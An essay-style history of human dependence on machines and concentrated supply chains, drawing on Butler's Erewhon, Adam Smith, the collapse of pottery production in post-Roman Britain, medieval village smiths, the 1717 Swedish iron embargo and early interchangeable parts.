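# Human Dependence on Machines and the Fragility of Concentrated Supply Chains

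## What dependence on machines means and when it is fragile

People depend on machines when they rely on tools, or on the products of tools, that they cannot make for themselves or do without at short notice. This dependence is as old as the stone axe, but since the Middle Ages production has moved from village workshops to distant factories, and a handful of plants now supply the whole world with some goods. A supply chain is the line of firms that turns raw materials into a finished product. Production is *concentrated* when a large share of a good comes from a few producers or places. Concentration often makes goods cheaper, but people have long disagreed about whether it also makes societies *fragile*, meaning liable to lose much of their output after a limited shock.

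The English writer Samuel Butler imagined dependence on machines at its most extreme in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country whose people have destroyed their machinery. The chapters called *The Machines* give the treatise that persuaded them to do it. In its thought experiment, people lose every machine at once, even knives, levers and clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanical laws, so that nobody can build replacements. Humanity would then "become extinct in six weeks", apart from a few stragglers who would sink below the level of monkeys within a year or two.

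The six-week figure is weak evidence, because Butler gives no calculation for it and the speaker is a fictional zealot. In the preface to the second edition, Butler hinted that the machine chapters parodied another book's misuse of analogy. The thought experiment does establish that humans depend on tools, since people without knives or clothing would be in trouble in any century. It doesn't show whether depending on a distant factory is riskier than depending on a village smith. The outcome also depends heavily on the assumption that people lose their knowledge along with their machines. People who lost every machine but remembered how machines work could begin again with stone and wood, provided they found food.

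The passage took nine years to reach this form. It began as *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing faster than plants or animals, and called for every one of them to be destroyed. He enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces this development in detail.

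The six-week figure does not appear in Butler's 1863 letter, where the nearest passage argues that machines depend on people. Butler compared this with Britain's dependence on its animals. If every animal in the country died while some catastrophe cut off all dealings with foreign countries, Butler wrote, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines without people would be at least as badly off. By 1872 Butler had reversed the comparison, so that people could not survive without machines. Unlike the later version, the 1863 one required two disasters at once, presumably because a Britain without herds could still have bought food abroad.

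*The Machines* later argues, more soberly, that a country that suddenly lost steam power would not return to life as it was before steam, because its population had grown on the strength of the engines. It would be like a country whose population had doubled overnight with no increase in food. Dependence can build up this way. A technique makes life easier, people multiply or rearrange their lives around it, and eventually the old way of living can no longer support them. The Erewhonians nevertheless destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, after arguing for several years over whether to spare a washerwomen's mangle. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

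### Why specialisation creates dependence

A century before Butler, Adam Smith gave the standard explanation of why people stop making things for themselves, in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A man with no training in pin-making could scarcely make one pin in a day, and certainly not twenty. Smith had seen a small, poorly equipped workshop where ten men divided the work into about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it and cutting it. Smith estimated that together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or over 4,800 each, at least 240 times what each man could have made alone. He attributed the gain to practice at a single task, the time saved by not changing tasks, and the machines that people invent when they attend to one operation all day.

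Dividing work increases output but also makes production more fragile, as the essayist T. Greer explains in a passage on the blog Isegoria. If ten men each make whole pins and one falls ill, the other nine can carry on making their few pins. But if the ten divide the work, losing one man and his equipment stops all production.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each man misses one day in twenty, independently of the others. Ten men working separately will almost never all be away on the same day, but the divided workshop runs only when all ten are present. The probability of that is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so the workshop is idle about two days in five. Its average output is still about 28,700 pins a day, compared with at most 190 from the ten men working separately. Pins keep, so the owner can store some for the idle days. With drinking water, the longest gap in supply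 would matter much more than the average.

Greer's picture is also a bit too bleak for the workshop that Smith saw. Some of its men already performed two or three operations, so one of them might have covered for a missing neighbour, though slowly and badly. Smith's figures for nails suggest how much output would fall. A blacksmith who was used to the hammer but new to nails could make two or three hundred poor ones in a day, about a tenth of the 2,300 or more made by boys who had never done any other work. *Substitutability* means how easily and how soon users can switch to another supplier or material. The loss of one specialist slows the work if substitutability is high and stops it if substitutability is low.

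Between firms, the same trouble takes the form of a *cascade*, in which a failure at one firm or place spreads to others that depend on it. A cascade requires a *chokepoint* and thin *buffers*. A chokepoint is a producer, plant or passage that most of a supply must go through and that is hard to replace, such as the only man in the workshop who can put heads on pins. Buffers are the stocks or spare capacity that cover a gap in supply. Many manufacturers have deliberately thinned their buffers through *just-in-time production*, in which parts arrive shortly before use. This saves storage costs but leaves little stock to use if deliveries stop.

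### Two opposed claims

Many people conclude from this that long, concentrated supply chains turn local failures into widespread ones. Quartz's *Human society is totally interdependent*, for example, argues that a generation ago an earthquake or a financial crisis mostly hurt the place where it happened, whereas now the damage can spread worldwide. The essay cites a comparison of 364 American metropolitan areas in the Great Recession, in which the most interdependent cities lost more output and took longer to recover. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the most interdependent cities were typically also the largest, and large cities differ from small ones in many other ways. The essay proposes a moderate remedy of local backups for global systems, like the small power grid that kept the lights on at Co-op City, a housing complex in the Bronx, during Superstorm Sandy in 2012.

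The opposing claim is that trade lets a place hit by shortage draw on places that were spared. Adam Smith made this argument about grain in *Digression Concerning the Corn Trade and Corn Laws*. Bad seasons are either too wet or too dry, and weather that ruins the crop on low, damp ground tends to favour the crop on high, dry ground. A large country with free internal trade therefore nearly always has grain somewhere that merchants can move. If all nations traded freely, Smith argued, the states of a continent would help one another as the provinces of an empire do, and the larger the continent and the easier the transport, the safer each state would be.

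Smith also recognised that very few countries traded freely. A neighbour with bad grain laws might become so desperate in a poor year that a small state, itself short of food, could not sell to it without risking famine at home. He allowed that a Swiss canton or a little Italian state might sometimes have to restrict its exports for this reason. So the case for safety through trade depends on the political willingness of other countries to keep selling when they are short themselves.

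The modern evidence leans somewhat towards Smith, at least for ordinary shocks. Baldwin and Freeman (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Risks and global supply chains* and found support for both sides. In one study they describe, Caselli and colleagues found that specialisation made countries more vulnerable to trouble in a single industry, while having suppliers and customers in many countries made them less vulnerable. In recent decades, the protective effect was larger for most countries. D'Aguanno and colleagues found no significant relation in the data between a country's involvement in global supply chains and the volatility of its economy. When they simulated *reshoring*, or moving production back to the country that uses the goods (the OECD calls this relocalisation), volatility rose because each country had fewer sources to draw on. Eppinger and colleagues simulated a world with no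 trade in parts and materials. National incomes were 3% to 70% lower, a loss far larger than any gain from shutting out foreign shocks. Most of these results come from models of ordinary trade, which may be a poor guide to a world war.

Both claims can be true, since they describe different arrangements. When a product needs all of its inputs, those inputs are in series, like the ten pin-makers, and each additional specialist is one more way for the work to stop. Suppliers who sell the same input are in parallel. If each of three suppliers fails in one year out of twenty, independently of the others, all three fail in the same year only once in 8,000 years. *Diversification*, buying the same input from several suppliers in different places, puts suppliers in parallel. International trade adds links in both series and parallel, because it splits production into more stages and gives buyers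 more sellers at each stage. The 8,000-year figure assumes that suppliers fail independently, but a war can close all three factories in the same week, and so can the failure of a fourth factory that supplies them.

### What the debate runs together

Distance and concentration are different supply chain problems, though people who worry about supply chains often treat them as the same. A town that buys flour from a hundred overseas mills has a distant supply with little concentration, while a town that relies on a single mill on its own river can lose its whole supply in one flood. Distance adds travelling time and the risk of a blocked route, and concentration determines how much supply disappears when one producer fails. The cost of reducing concentration varies enormously between goods. As Baldwin and Freeman point out, buyers of surgical masks can spread their orders at little extra cost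 because the technology is simple, but making advanced computer chips takes so much scale and skill that only a few suppliers exist. Bringing a factory home shortens the distance but increases concentration if that factory replaces several foreign ones.

Frequent small shocks and rare large ones also need separate treatment, because an arrangement that copes well with small shocks may do badly in a large one. Stephen Davies (2024) argues this from history in *From Regions to the World*. Past crises stayed within regions. For example, the cities of the Classic Maya collapsed in the eighth and ninth centuries while other civilisations carried on. Davies thinks the present world has in effect one civilisation, so a general crisis is less likely than the regional crises of the past but would be much more severe, with recovery unlikely if it ended in collapse. These odds are his judgement, since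 there has been no earlier worldwide civilisation to compare with ours. But his reasoning seems right, and it implies that a long record of quick recoveries from ordinary floods and factory fires, though good evidence about similar shocks, is rather poor evidence about a general stoppage.

A temporary shortage ends when deliveries resume, but the ability to make a thing may be lost permanently if the people who knew how have died or scattered and their tools are gone. Business researchers, whose terms Baldwin and Freeman explain, distinguish robustness, the ability to keep operating during a crisis, from resilience, the ability to recover from one in good time and at reasonable cost. *Resilience* is also used more broadly to cover both. Either way, a firm that plans its recovery normally counts on outsiders whom the disaster did not touch, such as machine-builders and engineers. *Recoverability*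 is the more basic matter of whether anyone can rebuild lost production from the skills, tools and materials that remain.

### Five questions

Five questions apply these distinctions to a particular good, and all five are asked about each of the nine cases that follow, from Roman pottery to a worldwide stoppage that has never happened. An everyday example to try them on is the day-labourer's coarse woollen coat in Smith's chapter on the division of labour. Smith counted a shepherd, a sorter, a comber, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver and several others among its makers, as well as the merchants and sailors who moved the materials. Even the shepherd's shears required a miner, a charcoal-burner, a brick-maker and a smith.

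1. How many producers are there? The answer differs from stage to stage. There are plenty of shepherds, but perhaps only one or two sources of a particular dye, and the stage with the fewest producers is where to look for a chokepoint.
2. How far away are they? The wool might come from another part of the country. Some of the dyer's materials came, in Smith's words, "from the remotest corners of the world", so a war at sea would threaten the coat's colour before it threatened the coat.
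3. How quickly can users find a substitute? An undyed coat is just as warm, so the loss of the dye is a nuisance and little more. Nothing so easy replaces the weaver, except another weaver.
4. How much stock is there? The labourer already owns a coat, and it will last for years. He might not notice if every loom in the country stood still for three months, though he would notice within days if the bakers stopped.
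5. Can anyone rebuild the lost production? If every pair of shears vanished and the smiths and furnaces remained, new shears would soon follow. If the smiths went too, and nobody else knew the trade, the country would be close to Butler's second condition.

A rough formula combines these answers. Let *s* be the share of supply that fails, *T* the number of days until users find a substitute or someone rebuilds the lost production, and *B* the number of days for which stocks can cover the missing part. If *T* is larger than *B*, the loss is about *s* × (*T* − *B*) days of normal supply. Suppose half the supply fails, replacing it takes sixty days, and stocks cover the first twenty. Users then lose the equivalent of twenty days' normal supply. With stocks for sixty days they would lose nothing, however concentrated or distant the producers were. The formula leaves out cascades, which can make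 the damage much larger than the loss of the missing goods. It also assumes that *T* is finite. If there is no substitute and nobody can rebuild the lost production, stocks of any size only delay the shortage.

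## Roman Britain: the loss of mass-produced pottery

People in Roman Britain lost the ability to make good everyday pottery and took almost three hundred years to regain it. In the fourth century, a few large potteries supplied most of lowland Britain, the south and east of the island, with cheap, well-made bowls, jars and dishes. Nearly all of them had closed within a generation or two of AD 400, and most people who still used pottery had crude vessels shaped by hand and fired in a bonfire. Archaeologists broadly agree on this outcome but disagree about how fast it happened and how far dependence on distant specialists was to blame.

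### How households got their pots

Roman pottery was unusual for its quality, its quantity and how far down society it reached, as the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins explains in *The Disappearance of Comfort*, an extract from his book *The Fall of Rome* (2005). A peasant in northern Italy might eat off plates from near Naples and keep liquids in a North African jar. Western Europe didn't have pottery this good, plentiful and widely used again until perhaps the fourteenth century.

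Pottery made in Britain travelled shorter distances. Potters in Oxfordshire made red tableware finished with slip (a thin coat of liquid clay) and mortaria, the gritty bowls in which Roman cooks ground food. Alice Holt Forest, on the border of Hampshire and Surrey, supplied plain kitchen pots to London and the south-east. Other large centres were at Much Hadham in Hertfordshire, in the lower Nene Valley near Peterborough and in south-east Dorset. Some centres had little competition in particular goods. The Oxfordshire kilns seem to have had a near-monopoly on mortaria in part of Kent, according to *The Roman Pottery of Kent* (Pollard, 1988).

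The archaeologist Simon Esmonde Cleary (2022), reviewing Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain*, writes that pottery production became concentrated in fewer, larger centres in the late fourth century. These centres depended heavily on the Roman state, which maintained the roads, kept them safe, and moved taxes paid in farm produce across the country. Some pots probably travelled as containers for this produce, and others as extra cargo. In the towns, low-value coins from the imperial mints made it easy to sell a cheap bowl to a stranger.

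In the fourth century, households in Baldock, a small town in north Hertfordshire, used pots from Much Hadham, Oxfordshire and the Nene Valley, as well as shell-gritted ware from north Bedfordshire. Pots from Alice Holt began to arrive in about 390. The kilns were roughly 25 to 100 kilometres away in a straight line, so the furthest were several days away by cart. A fire at one pottery would have had little effect on the town, because it could get most kinds of pot from more than one supplier. But all the suppliers relied on the same roads, coins and markets, so a single political failure could stop them all.

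### After AD 400

The mints of Gaul stopped striking small bronze coins in about 395, and hardly any new ones reached Britain after 402. *Coinage and Collapse?* (Walton and Moorhead 2016) gives one count of 27,736 coins from 388 to 402 across 140 British sites, although 22,822 of these come from the fort at Richborough in Kent. It lists only nine bronze coins from after 411 for the whole of Britain. People kept using old coins and clipped the edges off silver ones, probably to store the metal or make copies, but they left the emperor's head intact, presumably so that the coins would still be accepted. Coin use had dwindled by the early fifth century, though traces may have lasted until about 430.

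Most of the potteries were already winding down before 400, according to *The Fifth Century*, part of a 2016 *Internet Archaeology* article. There is very little evidence of kiln-firing after about 410. By around 420 potters had even stopped using the slow wheel, a very simple turntable.

Some people tried to make replacements themselves. *The Perils of Periodization* (Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming, 2016), which draws heavily on graves at Baldock, calls the earliest of these "slightly odd pots". One grave held a matching cup and jug whose maker had used a wheel, slip and a kiln, as an Oxfordshire potter would. But the clay only resembles Oxfordshire clay, and no known workshop made those shapes. A local potter was most likely copying goods that had stopped arriving.

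Mass-produced pots became rare, perhaps in the 420s or 430s, and handmade ones replaced them. Mourners at Baldock buried one older man with a miniature handmade jar that copied a shape mass-produced only at Sandford in Oxfordshire. A woman's grave held a lopsided handmade copy of a Nene Valley bowl. A grave at nearby Welwyn contained an almost identical bowl, so a small workshop may have served both places. An infant's grave held three vessels: a worn fourth-century beaker, a new handmade bowl and a dish from about AD 90 to 150. The family may have taken the dish from an abandoned cemetery a few hundred metres away.

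Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming do not think the odd pots were old ones that families had kept, because the shell-gritted ware that was so common in fourth-century Baldock seems to be missing from the fifth-century finds. If people had still been using old pots, some of it should have been there. A more serious objection to treating the Baldock pots as evidence of lost skill is that many are miniatures from graves, and a family might accept poor work in a grave gift that it would not accept in a cooking pot. The kilns at Bestwall Quarry in Dorset are better evidence. Their last potters still had wheels and kilns, but they prepared some of their clay badly, fired some pots badly and lined the kilns inexpertly. In Hampshire, where New Forest beakers had once been common, a grave at Alton held a clumsy attempt at a beaker with folded sides. *One British Thing* (2019) reasonably treats it as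 a sign that Roman habits continued into the fifth century. Its maker plainly knew what the pot should look like but lacked the skill to make it well.

Old pots covered part of the shortage. Fired clay doesn't rot, so families could keep using the pots they had and dig up buried ones. At Cadbury in Somerset, people cooked in cremation urns from cemeteries two hundred years old, according to a *London Review of Books* review of Fleming's *Britain after Rome*. These stocks may have lasted a generation or two, but nobody in Britain made wheel-thrown pottery on a large scale again until about 700. In the meantime people used handmade pots and, presumably, wooden vessels. These were poor substitutes, but people could survive without good pottery.

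Other skills largely disappeared too, including smelting iron and copper, making boards and planks, quarrying stone, commercial butchery, horticulture and tanning, according to the summary of Fleming's book in Boston College's *School Notes* (2021). Esmonde Cleary notes that smiths made most of the few metal goods of the fifth and sixth centuries from recycled Roman iron. Many of the fruits, vegetables and herbs that the Romans had introduced also vanished, some for a thousand years or more, because they couldn't survive in Britain without gardeners. According to the Boston College summary, the reasons for the breakdown "remain unclear".

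### Ward-Perkins's argument from specialisation

Ward-Perkins blames the depth of the fall on specialisation. In a passage that *The Danger Of Specialization* (2021) quotes at length, he argues that cheap pottery required many people. Skilled potters had to work in bulk to keep the cost of each pot low. No single district could use so many pots, so merchants and carriers had to distribute them over a wide area, where enough buyers had cash to spend. Hundreds of other people looked after the coins, roads, boats, wagons and inns.

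While this system worked, households bought good pots from specialists who sometimes lived hundreds of miles away, and the earlier local potters and their small sales networks died out. When the larger system failed, people therefore couldn't return to the old one. They started again from a lower level than their ancestors had reached and took centuries to recover. Butler makes much the same point about steam. Ward-Perkins argues that if the ancient economy had consisted of simple, largely self-sufficient districts, parts of it would have survived, damaged but recognisable.

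This lower starting point can be seen by comparison with the Iron Age, the centuries before the Roman conquest of AD 43. Ward-Perkins describes in *A Return to Prehistory?* how southern Britain then imported wine and pottery from Gaul, struck its own silver coins and had potteries that sold across whole regions. It also had coastal settlements, such as Hengistbury in Hampshire, that lived partly by trade. None of this appears reliably in the fifth and sixth centuries, though all of it had returned or was just beginning in about 700. One of the plainest objects in the treasure-filled royal grave at Sutton Hoo, from the early seventh century, is a pottery bottle of a kind that a peasant might have owned in Roman times. It was almost certainly an expensive import, because it was made on a wheel and nobody in Britain then used one.

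The comparison is a convincing measure of trade and manufacture, but not of how well people ate. The cause of the loss is harder to establish, and Ward-Perkins gives two explanations that don't quite match. In his argument about specialisation, he says people had lost their skills, but when he discusses the potter's wheel, he presumes that too few customers remained to support any specialist potter, and admits that this is hard to believe.

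If Britain had lost only the skill, a handful of immigrant potters could have restarted the industry, but even a hundred could not have done so without customers. A wheel is worth having only when a potter makes a lot of pots. To use invented numbers, a potter who makes 5,000 pots a year for households that each break ten needs 500 households within reach, all able to pay. With bad roads and no small change, there might be only fifty. That potter would farm for most of the year and build a few pots by hand when the family needed them, and the children would never learn to use a wheel.

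Britain probably lost the skill to make Roman-style pots first, and then the demand for them. The botched work at Bestwall suggests that skill was short in the early fifth century, while people still wanted these pots. But a shortage of skill can't easily explain a gap of nearly three hundred years, because potters in the Rhineland never stopped using the wheel and ships still crossed the Channel, so the skill could have been brought back. Modern manufacturers have also sometimes forgotten how to make a product, but they usually had a customer who would pay to have it made again.

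### Testing the argument

James Gerrard, in *The Ruin of Roman Britain* (2013), denies that either a violent cataclysm or an economic collapse ended Roman Britain. In his account, the Roman state disappeared and a society built around it had to change. Power passed from educated civilian landowners to leaders of warbands, and Britain returned to a set of "small worlds" that Roman rule had hidden. According to a 2023 review of Fleming's book, Roman Britain may have contained many different economies, some of them local and only loosely tied to the Roman one, so its end could be described as a change rather than a fall. That seems reasonable for people who had never bought much Roman pottery, but it seems to understate what happened at Baldock.

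Gerrard and Ward-Perkins both tie the timing of the collapse to the end of the empire. They disagree about whether the economy had a weakness of its own that made the outcome so much worse.

The speed of the decline is also in dispute. While working on a doctorate, Gerrard found that a surprising number of pottery specialists believed they had evidence of Roman pots being used, or even made, in the fifth century, but few had published it. A conference followed in 2012, and then a special issue of *Internet Archaeology*. *Romano-British Pottery in the Fifth Century* (Gerrard 2016) introduces that issue.

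Late Roman pots are hard to date because archaeologists rely largely on the coins found with them, and few new coins arrived after 402. A pot from 430 may lie beside coins of the 390s and look a generation older than it is. In *The End of Roman Pottery Production in Southern Britain*, Lyne (2016) argues that finds which archaeologists have dated to about 370 to 410 continue to 430 or 440. His best example is a dish with raised bosses, which potters made at or near Dorchester-upon-Thames for long enough that local Anglo-Saxon potters copied it. These later dates conflict with the early end given in *The Fifth Century*, although production may well have ended at different times in different regions.

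If Lyne is right, the potteries declined over about forty years, operating on a much smaller scale than before. This counts against a sudden cascade, but it doesn't suggest the industry was more resilient. Potters had a generation to train successors and find new ways to sell, and the craft still died out.

The south-west allows a rough comparison between local and distant supply. *Fifth Century Pottery in Devon and North East Cornwall* (Bidwell 2016) reports that potters in western Cornwall, who worked in a distinctive local clay, seem to have carried on throughout the fifth century. A local craft survived there when the large industries failed, as we would expect from Ward-Perkins's argument. But Roman rule had always been weak in the far south-west, so these potters also had less to lose when it ended.

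The evidence from Exeter supports his argument less well. In the last phase of pottery use there, nearly all the pots were either South Devon ware or black-burnished ware from farther away in south-east Dorset, and both stopped arriving at about the same time. Black-burnished ware is also a problem for any theory that relies on the loss of the potter's wheel. Its makers had always built it by hand, the simple technique other potters were about to fall back on, yet their trade with Exeter still ended. It seems they had no way left to transport and sell their pots.

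The archaeologist Eric Cline makes a similar argument about a much earlier collapse in his book *1177 B.C.*, as summarised by AIER, an American free-market research institute. In the Late Bronze Age, the kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean depended on bronze, which is about nine parts copper to one part tin. Cyprus had plenty of copper, but the main source of tin was in Afghanistan, over two thousand miles away. Cline suggests that these kingdoms had become so intertwined that the fall of one eventually brought down the others. The argument's main weakness is that, by his own account, changes in climate, earthquakes, invasions and rebellions all struck at roughly the same time. Together they might have ruined self-sufficient kingdoms too, so it is very hard to tell how much the trade links mattered, and Cline says only that internationalism "may have" contributed.

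### Why other provinces fared better

The Roman provinces make a better test than the Bronze Age kingdoms because they lost imperial protection at different times. In the West, complex economies failed in the fifth century, when the invasions came. Around the Aegean, they lasted until after 600 and then collapsed quickly, according to Current World Archaeology's review of *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*. Specialisation alone can't explain this timing, since the Aegean was just as specialised in 500, when it was still doing well.

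North Africa is the hardest case to explain if concentrated production caused the loss of mass-produced pottery. Its potters shipped tableware across the Mediterranean, much further than any British pottery sold its goods, and Ward-Perkins notes that they were still exporting in the second half of the seventh century, though on a shrinking scale. At Luna, a port in northern Italy where he has excavated, African sherds from the third and fourth centuries are everywhere, but sixth-century ones are rare. Potters in southern Italy and the Rhineland also went on selling practical wheel-made pots over fairly wide areas. Northern Italian potters still used the wheel, but by the seventh century their standard pot was a plain round cooking jar, whereas Roman kitchens had also had jugs, casseroles and serving dishes. Ward-Perkins knows of no region in the West that kept its full Roman range.

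The end of the state therefore better explains why Britain's potteries failed when they did. Concentration probably made the loss worse, because a few big centres needed distant customers to survive and most places had no local potter to take over. But many small potteries would also have suffered if they had depended on the same roads and coinage.

It is still unclear why Britain declined so much more than its neighbours, and Esmonde Cleary thinks Fleming's book could have said more about this. A lack of coins can't fully explain it. New coins also stopped reaching large parts of northern Gaul shortly after 402, as Gerrard points out, but for the most part nothing comparable happened across the Channel. The later start of complex trade in Britain than in Italy isn't enough either, because trade also developed later in the Rhineland. Perhaps Britain declined more because its towns, money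 and government all collapsed within a couple of generations, while parts of the Continent kept some of each. The recovery fits this explanation fairly well, since the first large Anglo-Saxon pottery industry to use the wheel, at Ipswich, started in about 700, just as silver coins and trading ports were returning to southern England.

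## The village blacksmith and the move to distant factories

An English village in 1500 could mend nearly all its tools but couldn't make the iron for them. Over the next five centuries, factories took over making the tools and then much of the mending. Farmers came to need fuel and electricity that they couldn't produce and could store only briefly, if at all. Ward-Perkins thought that simple, self-sufficient districts would have survived the fall of the Roman Empire. The medieval village came closer to that description than anything in lowland Roman Britain, but it was less self-sufficient than its reputation suggests.

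### What a village could do for itself

A smith heated wrought iron until it was soft and hammered it into shape on an anvil. Medieval ploughs were mostly wood, but they needed an iron share to cut under the soil and usually an iron coulter to slice it ahead of the share. Both wore down quickly on stony ground, and the smith restored them by hammering out the edge or welding on new metal. He also made horseshoes, nails, hinges, sickles and axes. Since he made each of these from start to finish, he could repair almost anything he sold. He could also make most of his own tools, though rarely the anvil.

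Nobody has a reliable count of medieval village smiths, partly because the word "smith" covered several trades. The many smiths in Sheffield's 1379 poll tax list made iron goods and did not shoe horses, according to the Yorkshire Historical Dictionary's *smith* entry. The 1851 census of Great Britain counted roughly 112,000 blacksmiths, about one for every 185 people. Many of them worked in shipyards and railway workshops, but most villages of a few hundred people could still have had a smith.

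Holt's *Mills in Medieval England* gives a total of 6,082 mills in Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086. The Mills Archive's *Early medieval mills and milling* puts the average at one mill for every 40 households. Historic England, the public body for heritage, thinks almost all communities had easy access to a mill. It wasn't always in their own village, since the survey recorded only about one mill for every two places. Holt points out that the distribution of mills depended on water, not population. In one dry part of Buckinghamshire, 67 parishes had twelve mills between them.

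Windmills, first recorded in 1185, filled many of these gaps. The bishops of Ely, whose manors lay across the flat country of eastern England, had four windmills in about 1220 and some 32 by 1250. In Huntingdonshire, windmills had replaced all seven watermills on the smaller streams by 1279.

If the local smith fell ill, a farmer could take his ploughshare to the smith in the next village, who was probably well. The next village's watermill was a less reliable backup because a hard frost or a dry summer could stop every mill along a small river at once. Many lords also required their tenants to use the manor's mill, which left them with one legal supplier even if other mills were nearby. Households could grind grain by hand if the lord allowed it, but the work was slow.

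### What came from outside

Iron was the most important thing that villages had to buy. King estimates in *The Iron Trade in England and Wales 1500-1815* (2003) that in 1500 the English used about four pounds of iron per person each year and imported perhaps more than three quarters of it, mainly from the Biscay coast of northern Spain. His figure for English production is uncertain. He allows in *Dataset*, a later note on his own work, that small English forges may have made as much as double his original estimate, in which case about three fifths of the iron would still have been imported.

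This trade was already old. Bolton Priory in Yorkshire bought Spanish iron in 1377–8, and the Yorkshire Historical Dictionary reports that Tudor cutlers around Sheffield preferred Spanish ore to the local ironstone. Steel was harder to get than iron, and *The Zenith of Iron* (King, 2016) explains that it remained difficult to make until the 1850s. People used it for springs and edge tools. To save steel, a country smith typically welded a thin strip of it onto an iron blade.

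Few inland villages had their own salt, which they needed to preserve meat, butter and fish. It came from coastal pans or the brine springs of Cheshire and Droitwich. Good millstones came from places with the right rock, such as the Peak District or, for those who could pay, the Rhineland.

The village depended on distant places for iron, millstones and salt, but it could go a long time between deliveries. At four pounds a head, 300 people used 1,200 pounds of iron a year, little more than half a ton. The smith could also rework scrap, and a village that had been buying iron for generations had plenty of it in old tools, hinges and cart fittings. A millstone lasted for years. Salt was probably the most urgent purchase, because a household that ran out in autumn could not preserve its meat for winter.

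Losing one village smith was only an inconvenience because others could do the same work, but all the smiths depended on the iron trade. The loss of the Spanish ports would eventually have troubled every smith who relied on them, though perhaps not for a year or more.

### The Swedish embargo of 1717

England's dependence on foreign iron fell in the sixteenth century and rose again in the seventeenth. Immigrant ironworkers from northern France brought the blast furnace to the Weald, a wooded district south of London, shortly before 1500. Between about 1540 and 1590 home production rose eightfold, and by 1590 it supplied 93% of the iron the country used. Production stopped growing after about 1620 because furnaces burned charcoal, and the growth rate of trees limited how much charcoal could be made. Demand kept growing, and Swedish iron filled the gap. By 1675 England made only about half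 of the iron it used.

In 1717 the government learned that Sweden, the main foreign supplier, was seeking money from Catholic powers by pretending to plan an invasion in support of the exiled Stuarts. It banned trade with Sweden for almost two years, and direct imports stopped almost immediately.

*Overseas Trade*, a chapter of King's thesis, uses customs records to show that merchants soon found ways around the ban. The Dutch had not joined it, so Swedish iron came through Holland. Königsberg and other neutral Baltic ports, which normally handled hardly any iron, shipped thousands of tons. In 1718 the Baltic ports outside Sweden sent out 7,712 tons, of which 4,650 went straight to Britain. English forges meanwhile raised their output from about 13,000 tons a year to 18,000. King finds only a modest effect on consumption, which rose from about eleven pounds per person to about twelve around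 the time of the embargo. These estimates are too coarse to rule out a few months of shortage in 1717.

Iron users paid higher prices, but people who had invested in the boom lost the most. Ironmasters built new works that began producing just as the ban ended. The market was soon glutted, Russian iron began to arrive as well, and a series of bankruptcies followed in the late 1720s. The episode is evidence that a distant, concentrated supply need not be fragile. England lost its direct trade with a country that had supplied about half of its iron, and got by because neutral merchants could reroute the metal and home forges could expand. The embargo would probably have hurt much more if the Dutch had joined it.

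### How factories changed repair

By 1770, people in England were using almost sixteen pounds of wrought iron a year each, four times as much as in 1500. Village smiths still shaped some of it, but workshops around Birmingham and Sheffield had long been selling ironware across the country. Over the next two centuries, most toolmaking moved into factories, and each step of the move affected repair differently.

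The Royal Navy began to make pulley blocks by machine in Portsmouth. Sailing ships needed great numbers of these wooden pulleys to handle sails and guns. By 1805 the engineer Marc Brunel and his partners had a steam engine driving 43 machines, according to *Dynamo*, a chapter of popular history. Ten unskilled workers were soon making 130,000 blocks a year, more than the six leading block-makers in Britain put together. This concentrated the navy's supply in one building, but it did little to make repairs harder, because a ship's carpenter could still carve a rough block at sea and standard sizes made it easier to carry spares. *Dynamo* also claims that Britain soon forgot how to build assembly lines. That seems too strong, since some of the Portsmouth machines stayed in use well into the twentieth century.

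Interchangeable parts changed repair much more. A gunsmith used to file each piece to fit the others, so nobody could sell spare parts and a gun's owner needed a maker nearby. In Paris in 1790, Honoré Blanc assembled about 1,000 gunlocks, the firing mechanisms of muskets, from bins of identical parts. He had shipped 11,500 gunlocks by his death in 1801. The new guns cost twice as much as ordinary ones, and French officials let the method lapse. It developed further in the United States. *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America* identifies the War Department as the main force behind the new techniques and their spread to other manufacturers.

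With interchangeable parts, repair takes less skill but needs more supplies. A soldier with a spare spring could fit it himself, and a unit with two broken guns could often combine them into one that worked. But a soldier without a spare was no better off than before, and worse off if the local gunsmith had since gone out of business. Buyers of standard machines are in much the same position today. They can get a part from the other side of the world in days but may have nobody nearby who could make one.

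Nails show how much people gained from factory production. When planters in colonial Virginia left their land, some burned down the houses to recover the nails. In 1645 the colony's assembly forbade this and offered them an equivalent number of nails instead. The American colonies were still importing nails from England more than a century later, often over 500 tons a year. Parliament wanted these imports to continue. *The British Iron Act 1750* (King, 2023) describes how Parliament encouraged Americans to make iron but prohibited various works for turning it into finished goods.

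The War of Independence then cut the trade. King estimates in his thesis that British iron and ironware reaching the mainland colonies fell from about 4.5 pounds per person in 1770 to 1.1 pounds in 1780. The northern colonies had their own forges, which softened the loss. After the war, American inventors built machines that cut nails from iron plate, and by 1892 the country's factories were making more nails from steel wire than they cut from plate. People no longer needed to burn houses to recover the nails, and few smiths found it worthwhile to make them.

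### Counting the blacksmiths

For several decades after factories took over his products, the American blacksmith made his living by repairing them. Atack and Margo (2017), in *Gallman Revisited*, studied what individual workshops told census-takers in 1850, 1860 and 1870. Workshops that mainly did general smithing and repairs accounted for about two thirds of the trade by value in 1850 and 85% by 1870. Many smiths described their work only as "blacksmith" or "jobbing", so the share of new goods in their output is uncertain. It was between 29% and 65% in 1850, and both the low and high estimates fell over the next twenty years.

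Factories won this business because their workers produced more. Workshops that specialised in farm implements had higher output per worker than blacksmiths who made the same things. Atack and Margo call this the "John Deere" effect. Deere was an independent blacksmith who designed a successful plough for the Midwestern prairie in the late 1830s. He formed a partnership to make it in quantity and moved the business to Moline, Illinois, in 1848.

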